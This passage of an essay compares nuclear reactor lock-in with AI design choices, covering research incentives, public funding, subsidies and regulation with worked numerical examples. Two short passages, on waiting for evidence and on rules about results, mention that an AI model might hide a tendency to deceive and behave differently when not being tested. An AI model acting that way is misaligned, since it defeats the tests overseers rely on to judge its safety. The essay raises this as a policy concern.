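In 2011 the economist Daron Acemoglu gave a reason to expect too little variety even when everyone is sensible. In his model, which Klinger and colleagues summarize, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and working on an alternative. Other people keep innovating, so an improvement made to the alternative today will probably be superseded before anyone needs it, which gives researchers less incentive to make it.

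Suppose a laboratory can make either an improvement to the standard design that is worth 8 immediately or an improvement to a rival design that will be worth 20 in five years. Each year there is a 30% chance that somebody else builds on the rival improvement and takes over its market. The laboratory has only a 17% chance of still holding that market after five years, so the rival improvement is worth about 3.4 to it, and it chooses the standard design. Society would have received the full 20 even if the laboratory had lost the market, because the later version would have included the laboratory's work.

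Acemoglu saw a partial remedy in researchers who work on unfashionable ideas out of interest or conviction, not just for money. Neural networks benefited from such people for decades. This makes the movement of academics into companies a concern. Klinger and colleagues' policy options include slowing that movement and drawing researchers from more varied backgrounds and disciplines.

### Paying for several designs

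A government can pay for the work that laboratories neglect. The Atomic Energy Commission did this and still ended up with light-water reactors, partly because most of the alternatives got only one demonstration plant each.

Whether it is a mistake to give each rival design only one trial depends on why trials fail. Suppose there is money for four trials, and each design has a 50% chance of being sound. If a sound design passes any trial half the time, testing four designs once gives a 68% chance of finding a sound one, slightly better than the 61% from testing two designs twice. But first attempts may usually fail for minor reasons, so that a sound design passes its first trial only 20% of the time and its second 80%. In that case, testing four designs once gives a 34% chance of finding a sound one, and testing two designs twice gives 66%.

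Reactors look more like the second case, since loose plates and leaking bearings caused much of the damage. New AI designs also have early software problems that engineers can fix. A funder with a limited budget should therefore probably back fewer alternatives and expect to pay for each one at least twice. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022) likewise said that valuing diversity in energy does not mean pursuing every option, and that dropping one that is too slow or too expensive is reasonable.

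Public money for alternatives in AI exists, but much of it goes to computing equipment that any kind of project can use.

| Effort | Money | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, Britain | £59 million, as announced in 2024 | Mathematical guarantees for AI in particular uses |
| LawZero, Canada | C$300 million from Canada and Germany, 2026 | Scientist AI |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million, as announced in 2023 | A national supercomputer for research |
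| National AI Research Resource, United States | $2.6 billion over six years, as proposed in 2023 | Computing and data for researchers |

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds risky research, runs Safeguarded AI. The programme grew out of Dalrymple's work on guaranteed safe AI, and Bengio joined it as scientific director in 2024, so the two best-known public efforts to develop a safer design share some people and ideas. Its original plan was to use powerful AI models to help build checked "gatekeepers" for systems such as electricity grids. Like LawZero's first products, these would add a safeguard to existing AI more than replace its underlying design.

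These sums are small by the industry's standards. If a leading model costs $1 billion to train, the whole Safeguarded AI budget would cover less than a tenth of that. Klinger and colleagues call this the scale problem, and they doubt that public research budgets can change the direction of AI unless governments also change what companies have reason to develop.

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, could run a trillion-token trial of a model like M2 in about ten hours, at the speed and computation per token assumed for MiniMax's tests. It could do the main training run in about twelve days if nobody else were using it. That is enough for university researchers to check a company's claim about a new form of attention. It would help much less with capsule networks, which run badly on such chips. The American National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024, with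 computing contributed by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Free computing time on the usual chips gives more people access to AI research, but it also draws them toward designs that suit those chips.

Officials may also choose badly, as Britain's changes of reactor policy showed. Klinger and colleagues note that researchers know better than officials how good and how unusual their own ideas are, and can present an ordinary project as a daring one to win funding. Ideas outside the mainstream are also harder to assess, so a programme that looks for variety will waste more money than one that backs established work. Backing several designs limits the damage from any one bad choice but doesn't help officials choose better.

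### Waiting before committing

David advised governments to stop the market from settling on one option before people had learned enough about the options. Hafstad supported something similar on a smaller scale, a comparison lasting a few months.

The value of waiting depends on what people would learn. Suppose design A is worth 100, and design B is equally likely to be worth 130 or 60. B is worth 95 on average, so a government that has to choose today takes A. If it could wait and learn B's true value, it would take B half the time and A the other half, for an average of 115. Waiting is therefore worth up to 15. But if the government has to rely on a study that is right only six times in ten, a favourable result raises B's expected value to 102, and waiting is worth about 1.

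Hafstad's comparison would have been more like the unreliable study. Cost estimates at the time had wide margins of error, and a few more months of calculation would have removed little of that uncertainty. Removing it would have required building and operating plants, which would have taken years.

Waiting for evidence is easier to justify for AI than for reactors, because a trial can produce measurements within days. The commitments most worth delaying are those that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters or building a data centre for one kind of chip. Waiting for evidence of safety is harder to justify, because a hidden tendency to deceive might not appear in any test developers know how to run.

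Delay has little value if nobody works on the alternative in the meantime, because the alternative falls further behind as companies improve the standard design. Delay also costs more when other countries don't wait. In the example, if the delay gave a rival country a one-in-five chance of taking a market worth 100, the expected loss would be 20, which is more than a certain answer is worth. Countries that waited together would avoid most of that loss, but each would have a reason to cheat. Collingridge thought competition narrowed choices anyway, because competitors come to see one technology as the future and compete only over who can do it better.

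### Subsidies that favour one design

A government that can't identify the best design could at least avoid paying for a particular one. Genus and Stirling draw this lesson from Collingridge, whose approach they think rules out special subsidies and tax breaks for favoured technologies. The Commission's 1962 offer for "proven technologies" and the American loans to Europe both broke this rule, because in practice they funded light-water reactors.

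Few governments subsidize the transformer by name, but many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which favours whichever design needs the most hardware. Suppose a laboratory can choose between two methods that each cost $100. The first needs $80 of equipment, and the second needs $20 of equipment and $80 of salaries. A 10% saving on equipment cuts the cost of the first to $92 and of the second to $98. Cheap enriched uranium favoured light-water reactors in the same way.

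Governments are tempted to keep doing this because they want results soon, which Klinger and colleagues call the incentive problem. Neutral treatment matters most before one design dominates the market, because refusing new subsidies would do little to reduce an existing lead. If utilities in 1970 had lost all public support that favoured light water, they would still have had trained engineers, suppliers and regulators for that design and almost none for helium-cooled reactors.

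### Rules about results

The American rules for light-water reactors limited the temperature of the fuel casing, a part that some other reactors don't have. AI law has avoided the most obvious version of this mistake, which is to write one design into the rules. The European Union's AI Act covers systems based on logic and stored knowledge as well as neural networks, and does not require or mention the transformer.

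The Act does make an assumption about scaling. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the same calculation as before, the main training run of MiniMax's M2 took about 1.7 × 10²⁴, roughly a sixth of the threshold. A more efficient design could therefore reach the same ability with fewer duties, so the rule gives developers a small reason to look for one, the opposite of what happened with reactors. But a safer design that needs several times as much computation, as Scientist AI might, would cross the threshold at a lower level of ability than a more dangerous one. The European Commission can partly correct for this by classifying models below the threshold as systemic risks too.

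Safety cases are more closely tied to today's designs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have long had to write them. If an AI developer's safety case depends on people reading the model's written reasoning, the case fails for a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of text. A regulator who accepted only that kind of evidence would make it harder to replace the current design. That might be the right decision, because readable reasoning is useful for safety, but the regulator should know that it is also choosing between designs.

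Regulators could instead specify the result, such as being able to detect a model's attempts to deceive, and let the developer choose the method. This works for reactors because inspectors can measure radiation, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for deception. Even after a thousand independent tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Until the measurements improve, rules about results may favour established designs, which have the longest test records.

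Klinger and colleagues suggest two changes that depend less on measuring safety in advance. Governments could penalize companies for AI failures, environmental damage and heavy use of personal data, which would give those companies a reason to pay for alternatives. Researchers could also develop benchmarks that show the strengths of other designs. Penalties for failure would have the opposite effect to the liability cap that protected American reactor owners, but they work poorly when the harm is so large that the company responsible could not pay for it.

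### How much variety to buy

Building several designs costs more than building one, even when officials choose well, because builders gain less experience with each design. Suppose each design gets 10% cheaper whenever the number built doubles, and the first unit costs 100. If builders make 64 units of one design, the last costs 53. If they make 16 units of each of four designs, the last of each costs 66, nearly a quarter more.

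An uneven split is much cheaper. With 56 units of the main design and eight of a rival, the last unit of the main design costs 54, about 2% more than if all 64 had been alike. The eighth unit of the rival costs 73, so buyers of the rival need help, but only for eight units. Those units keep engineers and suppliers in practice with the rival design in case the main one turns out to have a serious flaw. The better design may still not survive, since in Cowan's bandit model a rational planner can abandon a sound design after bad luck.

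Klinger and colleagues propose measuring how small such a share can be. They would use the economist Martin Weitzman's method for valuing biological diversity to find the level of activity below which a line of research dies out. The threshold is probably high for designs that need their own factories and operators, and the United States fell below it for fast reactors after 1994. It may be very low for ideas that need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Neural networks survived for decades on little money and then took over the field once suitable chips arrived, so modest support for symbolic methods or spiking networks could be enough to keep them available. Supporters of Scientist AI, by contrast, need to show that it works at the size of the leading models, and they will have to pay for that more than once if the first attempt goes wrong.
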